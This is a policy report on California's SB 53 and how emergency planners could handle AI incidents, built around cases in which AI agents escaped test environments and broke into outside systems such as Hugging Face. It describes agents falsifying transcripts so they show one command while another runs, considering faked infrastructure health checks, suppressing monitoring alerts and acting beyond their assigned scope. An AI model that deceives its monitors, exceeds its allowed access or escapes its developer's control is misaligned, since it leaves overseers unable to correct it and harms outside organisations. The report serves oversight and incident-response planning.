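After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and on 30 July reported three incidents. According to the Assembly committee's background paper, Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the infrastructure of three organisations. The models reached the open internet because the test environment was misconfigured, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken through a barrier.

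Meta also disclosed that its AI systems had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, according to Mission Local. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to another incident, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed it. Mission Local reported that SB 53 covered none of these incidents.

Anthropic found its three cases because it searched for them. Other developers may have similar cases in their records without knowing it. In July, when only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that the other companies' silence did not show that they had had none.

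### What Cal OES decided

On 10 August, two Assembly committees held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for Homeland Security at Cal OES, told them that the OpenAI attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

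SB 53's clauses on stolen weights and loss of control apply only when someone dies or is injured. Nobody was killed or hurt in the break-ins, so neither clause applies, even though the agents had plainly been outside OpenAI's control for days.

The attack fits the clause on catastrophic risk in some respects, because the agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But there is no sign of losses near $1 billion. On the looser reading of the clause, the actual amount of harm would not matter, but someone would still have to show that the attack carried a foreseeable and material risk of harm on that scale.

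Only the deception clause is left, and legislators may have had little reason to think about it. The committee's background paper for the hearing summarised SB 53 as covering incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and did not mention deception.

### Did the agents deceive their developer?

METR published its findings on falsified records sixteen days after the hearing. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so many looked for ways to alter what the transcripts showed. They developed a way to make a transcript display one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear evidence of falsification in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it evaluated. All the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

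This was certainly deceptive, but it is less certain that the agents used deception against OpenAI "to subvert" its controls or monitoring, as the clause requires. Whenever METR found agents explaining why they wanted to falsify records, they were trying to deceive the automated scorer. OpenAI ran the scorer, but used it to grade the agents, which is not obviously a form of control or monitoring. But the same transcripts were the main record of what the agents had done, so falsifying them also damaged OpenAI's ability to monitor the agents, whatever the purpose.

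Another of METR's findings fits the clause better. Agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, and in some examples they considered faking the routine health checks that OpenAI's infrastructure ran on their computing environments. If an agent did this, it deceived its developer's monitoring in a fairly ordinary sense. But METR gives few details, and this part of its analysis relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol.

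### Was it a test "designed to elicit" deception?

KQED reported that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Mission Local similarly described the act as covering incidents outside an evaluation. The act's exception is narrower than these journalists' readings. It covers only tests designed to elicit deception, whereas ExploitGym measures hacking.

The details of the test support a narrow reading. The testers instructed each agent to use one particular flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The impossible tasks, which pushed agents towards cheating, were an accident. To test for deception, the testers would have set up such a temptation deliberately and watched what the model did.

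OpenAI could reply that deception was part of what the test invited, because it had removed the safeguards so that the models would attack as hard as they could, and hacking often consists of tricking a computer system. This seems the weaker argument, because the test invited attacks on assigned targets, not on OpenAI's own systems. Some of the earlier activity also took place in training runs rather than evaluations, although OpenAI's account of those episodes describes forbidden communication and internet access more than deception.

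### Did catastrophic risk materially increase?

Cal OES's best defence is the clause's last condition, which requires the deception itself to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Alarming hacking is not enough. METR mostly found small experiments with a method for cheating on a test. The research model was never meant for public use, and OpenAI has since locked it away. Some agents also showed restraint. One proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering.

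The opposing argument is that the episode revealed a dangerous combination of abilities. Hundreds of agents cooperated on an attack that they acknowledged in their reasoning was out of scope, and some learned to falsify the records that humans would use to find out about it. A group of agents with a more harmful aim could use the same skills. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, calls the incident "a major warning shot" but stresses that this is a personal opinion.

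An incident can reveal an existing danger without increasing it. SB 53 doesn't specify whether "increased" means that the event made a catastrophe more likely or that it gave people reason to think one more likely than they had thought. The incident probably wasn't reportable under the first interpretation, but there is a reasonable case that it was under the second. Cal OES's answer seems defensible because of the condition on risk, not because the agents were taking a test.

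A later disclosure may fit the clause better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If these agents were doing ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. Whether the episode was reportable would then depend on whether the agents used deception and, again, on the increase in risk, which the clause does not define.

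### Would the vetoed bill have covered it?

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. He told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident because an event could qualify under it in several ways.

The text of the bill supports him. Its list of reportable events included failures of technical controls and autonomous actions that no user had requested. The bill also required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could still have disputed whether that requirement was met, but the state would not have needed to show an injury or deception.

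Calvin goes further, arguing that SB 1047 might have helped prevent the incident because it would have led to mandatory audits and required companies to take measures against loss of control. This is possible, but OpenAI's staff had already seen several warnings and carried on, and an auditor who visited once a year could easily have missed a message board that appeared in May. A former OpenAI employee estimated more generally that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years.

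The Governor's office replied that critics were ignoring SB 53. Its spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Mission Local that the act "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is true only in a limited sense, because changing the list of incidents would take a new law.

Newsom argued in his veto message that SB 1047's focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Two members of Congress who opposed the bill, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, said after the attack that they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation. OpenAI's leaders also opposed SB 1047, but since the attack they have called for a stronger SB 53.

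Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company met SB 53's thresholds for an incident report when the act passed. She added that it was still unclear whether anyone was complying with it. An absence of reports could mean that nothing reportable has happened, or that companies are not reporting.

### The state's lawsuit

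California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has pursued the incident separately. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and wider monitoring of whether AI companies comply with state law. Bonta's office served the subpoena on 30 September and sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

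The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights shared by a whole community. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026), Bonta's office accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public.

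According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of the full set. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint describes the company's response to subpoenas as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

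Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The penalties would be trivial for OpenAI unless the court counted very many violations, so the other orders probably matter more.

OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It pointed to its technical report, the independent investigation, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. The state has not yet proved its allegations in court.

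### Proposals to widen the definition

In paragraph 3(d) of Executive Order N-9-26, the Governor of California asked for advice on expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The Government Operations Agency had until 16 November to advise on whether this change was technically feasible and likely to work. The agency favoured expansion in its November report, but neither the order nor the report changes what companies must report now.

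The order provides a practical test, since any new wording should cover the known cases. Removing only the injury requirement from the loss-of-control clause might not achieve this. OpenAI clearly lost control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But in Anthropic's three incidents, the company had mistakenly left a route to the internet open, and its lawyers might argue that it could have stopped the models at any time. A clause on unauthorised access to another organisation's systems would avoid this argument and cover the Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta incidents, and probably the German website incident.

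Such a clause would still apply only once there was a victim. For an earlier warning, the state would also need to be told when agents take unauthorised control of their developer's own systems. OpenAI found evidence of this on 5 July, six days before its agents entered Hugging Face's servers. A report that day would have let the state ask why the tests were about to resume, but a report two weeks later would have been too late for that.

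The complaint's figure of more than 80 incidents gives a first idea of how many reports a wider definition might produce. Even a small staff could read 80 reports from one company, but it could not read one for every note an agent left in the package store. The wording would therefore have to separate serious boundary breaches from the many small irregularities that precede them.

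## What does the state learn, and how fast?

A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to send Cal OES four pieces of information. That is reasonable for keeping a record of AI failures, but running a response requires more information sooner. If lives are in immediate danger, the developer must report the incident within 24 hours, but it can do this by calling the police, and Cal OES might not hear about it for another two weeks.

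### How a report reaches Cal OES

Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, and members of the public may. Both file through the same online portal. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the form has to ask for:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain description
- whether it involved internal use of a frontier model, meaning use by the developer itself

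The list leaves out the developer's name, the model's name and a telephone number. Cal OES can presumably ask for these too, because the act sets only the form's minimum contents. But the state would probably struggle to penalise a developer for leaving an extra question blank.

The 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the incident. Three of the four kinds of incident require harm, so a developer could argue that the period starts only when it learns of the harm. Suppose it finds out on 1 June that an agent broke into a hospital's computers, and on 1 July that a patient died as a result. Its report might be due on 16 July, more than six weeks after it learned of the break-in. If the developer discovers more after filing, it may send an amended report but does not have to.

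Cal OES must review reports from developers, but it is not required to review those from the public. This is a weakness because the victim is sometimes the first to know about an incident. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face told local police about the attack on its systems before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. A water utility in the same position could file a report through the portal, but Cal OES would have no legal duty to read it.

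A developer that finds an incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. Cal OES might qualify, but the act doesn't name it, and it doesn't require the agency that receives the report to pass it on to Cal OES. A police officer who is told that an AI agent is interfering with a hospital may well not know that the state has a unit for such reports.

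### Summaries of internal risk

Large developers also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives to the agency in writing.

The summaries could be more useful to planners than the incident reports because they can arrive before anything goes wrong. They are also the only regular reports the act requires about models that a company never releases, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 requires public transparency reports only when a developer makes a new or substantially modified model available to others.

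The developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and the act sets no minimum content for either. Cal OES has no express duty to review the summaries. A company that had not understood why its agents' improvised message board mattered would presumably have left it out.

Cal OES must restrict "any reports related to internal use" to staff with a specific need to know. This rule clearly covers the summaries, and it may also cover an incident report if the developer answered yes to the fourth question on the form. The agency would need to decide in advance which duty officers have access, or it could lose hours deciding during an emergency.

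### Who else may see the reports

Incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and residents cannot use that law to obtain them. The legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

Cal OES may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. It must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The sharing provision does not mention the risk summaries.

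The list of recipients also omits counties, cities, hospitals, utilities and other states, although a county would often lead the first response. Cal OES could probably warn a county of a danger without handing over the report, but a cautious lawyer might read the list as complete. The county could not easily solve this by passing its own reporting rule, because SB 53 overrides local laws adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

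From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the Legislature and the Governor with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity will be difficult with so few companies. If the report described one death involving a hospital's AI agent, anyone who had followed the news could probably name the developer. Cal OES may therefore say very little about individual cases, even though those details would be the most useful to other emergency planners.

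### Penalties and the federal alternative

A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation is, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they don't.

A developer's group is not always obvious. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, xAI and OpenAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and OpenAI was the only large one. More companies have probably crossed the thresholds since then. SB 53 does not require developers to register, so Cal OES has no official list to check incoming reports against.

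The Attorney General can also seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a company promised in its framework to call Cal OES within an hour, the state could enforce that promise, so cautious companies have a reason to promise less.

Under SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then meet the state's reporting rules by declaring that it intends to follow the federal standard and following it. If it makes that declaration and falls short of the standard, it violates SB 53.

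The federal standard does not have to require any report to California, so Cal OES could designate a standard and stop receiving reports from the companies that chose it. It would make sense for the agency to get the federal government to promise prompt copies of reports first. KPMG, the accounting firm, considers it unclear whether deferring to federal rules in this way would protect state AI laws from federal challenges. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, so the state might not learn about some government work at all.

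### What SB 53 does not let Cal OES do

The act tells Cal OES to collect reports, protect them, review those from developers and summarise them each year. It gives the agency no power to:

- inspect a developer's offices or computer systems
- demand logs, transcripts or other records
- make a developer answer follow-up questions
- order a developer to preserve evidence, stop a model or warn its customers
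- change the definition of an incident or shorten the deadlines

The agency's only express power to write regulations under the act concerns which federal standards count as equivalent.

Other laws may fill some of these gaps, since SB 53 leaves existing legal duties in place. The Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI for information, but in an investigation that began after the attack. Whether the state could order a shutdown under its emergency powers is a separate question.

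The European Commission's AI Office is much better equipped. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, carry out evaluations, request access to models and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the maximum fine would be $15 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Next Web reported that the unit that uses these powers had 36 people when the powers took effect, so it may be slow to use them.

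Ziosi and her co-authors describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. However, Cal OES has very few ways to verify the incident reports it receives.

### One incident, five deadlines

New York's developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which normally regulates banks and insurers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York uses a "reasonable belief" standard, so a company will not be able to wait until it is certain before reporting. It also lists penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations and a developer registration programme, which California lacks. But New York's form will have the same four fields as California's, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

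Illinois's choice of agency is closer to California's. Reports will go to the state's emergency-management and homeland security agency and to its Attorney General, as KPMG explains in its comparison of the three laws. The reporting deadline is also 72 hours, according to the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires incident reports for the most capable general-purpose models "without undue delay", but sets no fixed deadline. The Code of Practice interprets this as 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems, sets similar limits. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), these are 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise.

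Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, a large developer discovers that an agent running on its model has changed drug doses at a hospital in Fresno. Staff ordered the agent to stop, but it carried on and a patient died. The agent still has access to two other hospitals. The developer accepts that the incident is a loss of control. It sells the model in all three states and in Europe.

| Who must hear | Limit | Latest time |
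|---|---|---|
| An appropriate police or public safety agency | 24 hours | Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| The European AI Office | 10 days | Thursday 11 March |
| Cal OES | 15 days | Tuesday 16 March |

The European date assumes the ten-day limit for reporting a death, and the out-of-state dates assume that those laws cover harm that occurs in California. The Illinois date also assumes that reporting there starts in January 2027, when the law firm Wilson Sonsini expects most of the act to take effect. Tech Jacks Solutions gives 2028, in which case the developer would not yet have to report this incident to Illinois. On these assumptions, California's emergency agency could be the last to learn of the incident, twelve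 days after a financial regulator in New York, even though the patient died in California. A sensible developer would send the same four answers to everyone at once, but California law would not require this.

European reports are also much fuller. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, the code requires a timeline, the harm caused, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's role, any corrective action and an analysis of the root cause. Companies must send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Commission has published a template and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. SB 53 offers no such assurance, so a company that expects to be sued may word its "short and plain" description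 cautiously.

### Sorting the reports

Triage means deciding which reports need action first. In the Fresno case, the form might give the date, the words "loss of control causing death", two sentences about the drug doses, and a "no" on whether the incident involved internal use of the model. An official could tell from this that the incident was serious and that a customer was using the model. The county would have its own records of the death.

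The official could not tell whether to send anyone anywhere. For that, the developer would need to answer four other questions, preferably by telephone:

- **Is it still running?** If so, Cal OES has an emergency. If not, it mainly has an investigation to pass on.
- **Where is it running?** The agent might be on the developer's servers, the hospital's own machines or a rented computer that nobody has identified.
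- **Who can stop it?** A developer can usually cut off a model on its own servers. It may have no control over a stolen copy.
- **Who is affected?** The two other hospitals need a warning, and they may not know that they use the same agent.

The developer will often be unable to answer the last question. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) examined cases in which a developer sees the dangerous event, such as a model helping someone with a weapon, but cannot see the harm because it happens outside the company's systems. The paper proposes escalating before harm is confirmed if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results.

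An emergency agency is well placed to address the third condition. A developer might know that a user asked detailed questions about a toxin, while a county health department knows only that eleven people have the same unexplained symptoms. Cal OES already works with the county and could connect the two pieces of information if the developer reports in time. Under the current definition, Cal OES might not hear from the developer until the harm had been traced to the model.

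While reports are rare, Cal OES could call every developer that files one and treat "we don't know" as "yes" until the answer is known. It doesn't need an elaborate scoring system for so few reports, and a false alarm would take an hour or two of staff time. If a wider definition brought in hundreds of reports, the agency could limit this approach to cases where a model had reached outside systems or the developer couldn't confirm that the model had stopped.

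Ziosi and her co-authors count triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It seems too early to fix detailed categories, since hardly anyone has experience sorting AI incident reports.

 

### Are companies complying?

There is little public evidence of what the state learns. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. On 27 October, her committee held an oversight hearing on the law's results and questioned company executives and experts about cases where developers had lost control of agents. She promised a "comprehensive" package of bills for the next session, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026).

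The first legally required count of incidents will come in the annual report due from January 2027. A count of zero would not show that companies were complying, because they might have missed incidents. The Attorney General's allegation that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times doesn't establish whether companies were complying either, because many of those cases may have fallen outside the law's definition of an incident.

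Independent audits would help, but California does not require them. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes two other state laws on auditing. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for government-approved auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029. New California laws usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent (Moses, 2026), so a bill passed in 2027 might not change what Cal OES receives until 2028.

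In Europe, too, outsiders have difficulty judging compliance. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on the German website its agents took over in the spring, but would not say when the company filed it. The date determines whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company planned to take.

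### What the companies have planned

In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Two of the five had made limited promises to notify governments. Anthropic said it would tell a relevant US government body if a model needed more than its second level of safeguards. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" information if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Both promises concern what a model can do, so neither clearly covers an agent that has already escaped.

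OpenAI told the institute that it had formal response plans with escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff, and that it could withdraw a model worldwide, as it had done after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. But the following June, its on-call staff let a test continue after agents had taken over part of the company's internal infrastructure. A written plan is weak evidence of how a company will behave when the warning signs are ambiguous.

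The Chinese developer Z.ai gave the most detailed answers. It said it had a named incident commander, a 24/7 duty roster, and 24-hour contacts at relevant government agencies. It also said it had run at least one full live drill in the past year and could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. These are the company's own statements, but the arrangements they describe are very close to what an emergency manager would want from a developer.

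SB 53 has since required large developers to cover incident response in their frameworks. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the process at one unnamed laboratory. Staff report worrying model behaviour through an internal chat platform, and others decide how closely to investigate. Possible responses include reversing the damage, adding security or monitoring fixes, changing how the company trains its models, and telling the public. The paper does not list calling an emergency agency as a response, although it notes the laboratory's duty to report under SB 53.

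Companies have also changed their practices since the summer. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told legislators in August that the company had reviewed 141,000 test logs, halted testing, notified the affected organisations and brought in an outside group (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). In November, OpenAI said it now monitored all internal uses of its models that involve tools (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026). Better monitoring should let developers discover incidents sooner, but it will help Cal OES only if the person who sees the alert knows whom to call there. The agency could ask each developer now to exchange round-the-clock contacts.

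## What can planners borrow from cyber incident response?

Cal OES receives AI incident reports through its cybersecurity centre, so its planners will probably look first to cyber incident response. Much of it carries over well, including how responders report incidents, divide responsibilities and keep services running. It fits less well in the middle of a response, when responders have to contain an attacker and remove whatever let the attacker in. With a frontier model, both steps may depend on the company that built the model.

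### The response cycle

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes widely respected guidance on handling cyber incidents. The 2012 version described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Incidents were fairly rare then, and organisations usually dealt with each one in a day or two.

The current version, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), reports that recovery now often takes weeks or months. It arranges the same work under six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are ongoing, while Detect, Respond and Recover deal with the incident itself. Planners will come across both versions because federal guidance for emergency managers still uses the four phases.

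| Step | Function in the current guidance | What responders do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Govern, Identify, Protect | Assign authority, list assets, keep logs and backups |
| Detect | Detect | Watch for unusual activity and declare an incident when it meets set criteria |
| Analyse | Detect, Respond | Establish what happened, why, and how far it spread |
| Contain | Respond | Stop the incident from spreading |
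| Eradicate | Respond | Delete malicious software, close stolen accounts, fix the flaws the attacker used |
| Recover | Recover | Restore systems from clean copies and check that they work |
| Learn | Identify (Improvement category) | Share lessons as soon as they emerge and change plans to match |

NIST takes its definition of an incident from federal law. The definition covers violations of security policy and anything that "actually or imminently" jeopardises information or computer systems without lawful authority, even if nobody is hurt. By this standard, OpenAI had an incident as soon as its agents took over the internal package store, two weeks before they entered Hugging Face's servers. Cal OES could use this wider definition to decide when its own staff should act, although SB 53 still determines what companies must report.

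### When the intruder is a model

NIST's guidance on preparation calls for a written policy on who may disconnect or shut down equipment. An organisation that uses an AI agent also needs a way to work without it. If a water utility uses an agent to adjust its pumps, disconnecting the agent stops the adjustments, so someone has to know how to run the pumps by hand.

An AI agent's harmful actions can be harder to detect than those of a human intruder, who often stands out on a network. The agent may already have a login and permission to do many things, so its harmful actions can look like ordinary work. Nelson and colleagues point out that a service provider may notice an attack before its customers do, because it can compare events across all of them. An AI developer may have the same advantage. A hospital might see one strange drug order, while a developer monitoring for such orders could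 see similar ones at forty hospitals.

They also advise organisations to take outside complaints seriously when told that their systems are attacking someone. This advice would not have helped in July 2026, because Hugging Face didn't know whose agents were attacking it and so couldn't complain to the organisation responsible.

During analysis, investigators should rely where possible on logs that an agent could not have changed, such as those on the victim's network equipment, because agents in the OpenAI test had experimented with falsifying their transcripts. A model's written reasoning can help explain what it was trying to do, but investigators can't assume that the reasoning is complete or truthful.

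Responders contain an ordinary attack by isolating the compromised machine, closing the account or blocking the traffic. NIST also suggests authorising internet and cloud providers to act automatically against some attacks. These measures can protect a victim from an AI agent too, but they don't stop the agent from attacking someone else. If copies of a stolen model are running in several rented cloud accounts, responders can't end the incident by isolating one machine.

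Responders sometimes delay removing an intruder so they can gather evidence. NIST's guidance warns that the intruder may gain further access in the meantime. This danger seems greater with AI agents, since hundreds of them can work at the same time and share what they find.

Eradication normally includes patching, or correcting the software flaw that the attacker used. Responders should still do this after an AI break-in. But a model's tendency to break rules comes from its training, so there is usually no line of code to correct. The developer can retrain the model, restrict its tools or add filters, but will have difficulty proving that any of these has solved the problem.

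The more conventional part of eradication is finding everything the intruder left behind. In July, OpenAI at first missed the material its agents had stored and another running version of its research model. NIST's guidance warns that an incident can continue unnoticed on other possible targets if responders only glance at them.

For recovery, NIST recommends fixing the root cause before a system returns to normal use. Applied strictly, this could keep a misbehaving model switched off for months, because researchers may not be able to explain its behaviour. A more practical test might be whether new restrictions on the model would have stopped the same sequence of events. Meanwhile, a hospital or utility can restore its service while the model stays off.

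### What the emergency manager does

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) worked with CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, on a guide for state and local emergency managers, *Planning Considerations for Cyber Incidents* (2023). FEMA expects these managers mainly to deal with the consequences of an incident, not to be technical experts. They may be well into the response before anyone realises that the cause is a computer problem. Finding out whether someone caused it deliberately can take days or months.

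FEMA's guide suggests planning for the effects of a cyber incident and lists seven: loss of power, internet access, local networks, voice communications, local computer equipment, data, and key IT staff. This applies the all-hazards principle to computer failures, and it is probably the guide's most useful idea for AI planning.

In one of the guide's scenarios, a resident complains that the tap water smells of bleach. An inspector tests it by hand and finds too much chlorine, although the control system shows normal readings. The utility suspects tampering but needs time to confirm it, and meanwhile tells customers not to drink the water. The emergency manager opens the operations centre, works out which areas are affected and helps coordinate drinking water supplies.

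If an AI agent had changed the chlorine settings, the first few hours would be much the same. The emergency manager would then have to ask which other utilities used the same agent, since it might be making the same mistake at all of them. The inspector's test would be just as important, because it would not depend on the system that had gone wrong.

To answer that question quickly, the manager would need a list made in advance. FEMA recommends an inventory of critical services, their owners and what they depend on, including outside suppliers of electricity, internet access and software. A state could add a column for any AI model a service uses and its supplier. Private owners may not want to share this information, so FEMA's guide suggests confidentiality agreements.

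Some of FEMA's communication advice also applies directly. Staff who suspect an intruder is in their systems should report it on a separate telephone, because the intruder may be reading their email. Officials should not publicly blame anyone until qualified investigators have identified the source.

FEMA also recommends agreeing on triggers for starting and ending a response. A cyber incident can be severe from the first minute, unlike a hurricane, which usually gives some warning. A response might end when responders have fixed the root cause or when the situation is stable, but only the second is realistic if someone still has a stolen model.

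### How states organise their plans

States have been writing plans for large cyberattacks for years. The National Governors Association's *State Cyber Disruption Response Plans* (2019) reviewed 15 publicly available plans. These plans are broader than those IT departments keep for their own networks because they involve emergency managers, police and other agencies.

Nine of the 15 states wrote the plan as an annex to their emergency operations plan, two as an appendix, and two as a stand-alone document. One state spread the material throughout its main plan, and one created a separate emergency support function, a standing group of agencies responsible for one kind of task. The review is seven years old and left out plans that states kept private, so the current mix may be different.

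States disagreed more about who should be in charge. Six gave the lead to their IT agency, six had IT and emergency management or homeland security lead jointly, and three chose emergency management or homeland security alone. The other roles were fairly consistent:

- The chief information officer's staff repair and restore computer systems.
- Emergency managers handle the effects on the public and coordinate resources.
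- The police investigate.
- Fusion centres, where agencies pool intelligence, share information within the state and with other states.
- The National Guard supplies additional cyber specialists.

These groups can have conflicting goals. The chief information officer may want to wipe and rebuild a server that the police want to keep as evidence, while the emergency manager mostly wants the 911 system working by evening. FEMA recommends a unified coordination group, in which senior people from each organisation agree on priorities.

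A sensible rule would be for the IT agency to lead while the damage is confined to government networks, and for the emergency manager to take over when the public starts to lose essential services. FEMA gives similar advice, saying that the emergency manager should support the response in some incidents and lead it in others, such as when an attack physically damages a water plant.

Colorado had to work much of this out during a real attack. In 2018, ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, infected 150 servers and 2,000 computers at the state's transportation department. The governor declared a state of emergency, the first for a cyberattack. Colorado later concluded that training its cyber responders in the incident command system might have reduced friction. Its plans for keeping services running had not anticipated the problems a cyberattack would cause. The National Guard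 helped greatly, and the state recommended arranging such support in advance.

In 2021, Michigan ran an exercise simulating simultaneous cyberattacks on several local governments and schools, and updated its plans while preparing for it. The state also has a Cyber Civilian Corps, whose trained technical volunteers help with local incidents on request. A similar group of academics and independent AI researchers could give California advice that doesn't come from the developer involved in an incident.

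California's Cal-CSIC already brings together most of the right organisations, but it lacks someone who understands frontier models. The National Governors Association recommended a leadership group of the chief information officer or chief information security officer, the homeland security adviser, the head of the National Guard and the emergency manager. Their organisations are all core members of Cal-CSIC, and the director of Cal OES is also the state's homeland security adviser.

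### Severity levels

Responders use severity levels to decide how many people to call and how quickly. CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, in effect since 2017, set out these levels:

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Emergency | An imminent threat to critical infrastructure services on a wide scale, the stability of the national government, or American lives |
| Severe | Likely to have a significant impact on public health or safety, national or economic security, foreign relations or civil liberties |
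| High | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on any of these, or on public confidence |
| Medium | May have an impact on any of these |
| Low | Unlikely to have such an impact |
| Baseline, minor | Highly unlikely to have such an impact |
| Baseline, negligible | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential |

Once an incident meets the criteria for High, CISA suggests that the affected agency designate it as major. The government then also treats it as a "significant cyber incident", which calls for close coordination among federal agencies and often with private companies.

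The scale is based on likely effects, so an incident can rank highly before anyone is hurt. SB 53 mostly defines incidents by harm that has already happened. Many states have had their own versions of the scale. The National Governors Association praised Connecticut's, which gave each level a communications procedure and criteria for moving up or down. Five of the 15 states had no detailed scale and only described when the plan would start.

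To choose a level, CISA scores eight attributes, including the effect on services, the kind of information lost, the difficulty of recovery, and where in the network the activity took place. Some of these would work badly for AI. Suppose intruders steal a frontier model's weights. The developer's services continue as normal, and the theft counts as a breach of proprietary information, the same category as a stolen trade secret. CISA would also estimate the potential national impact, but it defines this as the impact of losing the affected organisation's services, which leaves out what the thieves could do with the model. A state could keep the seven levels and add a question about this kind of misuse.

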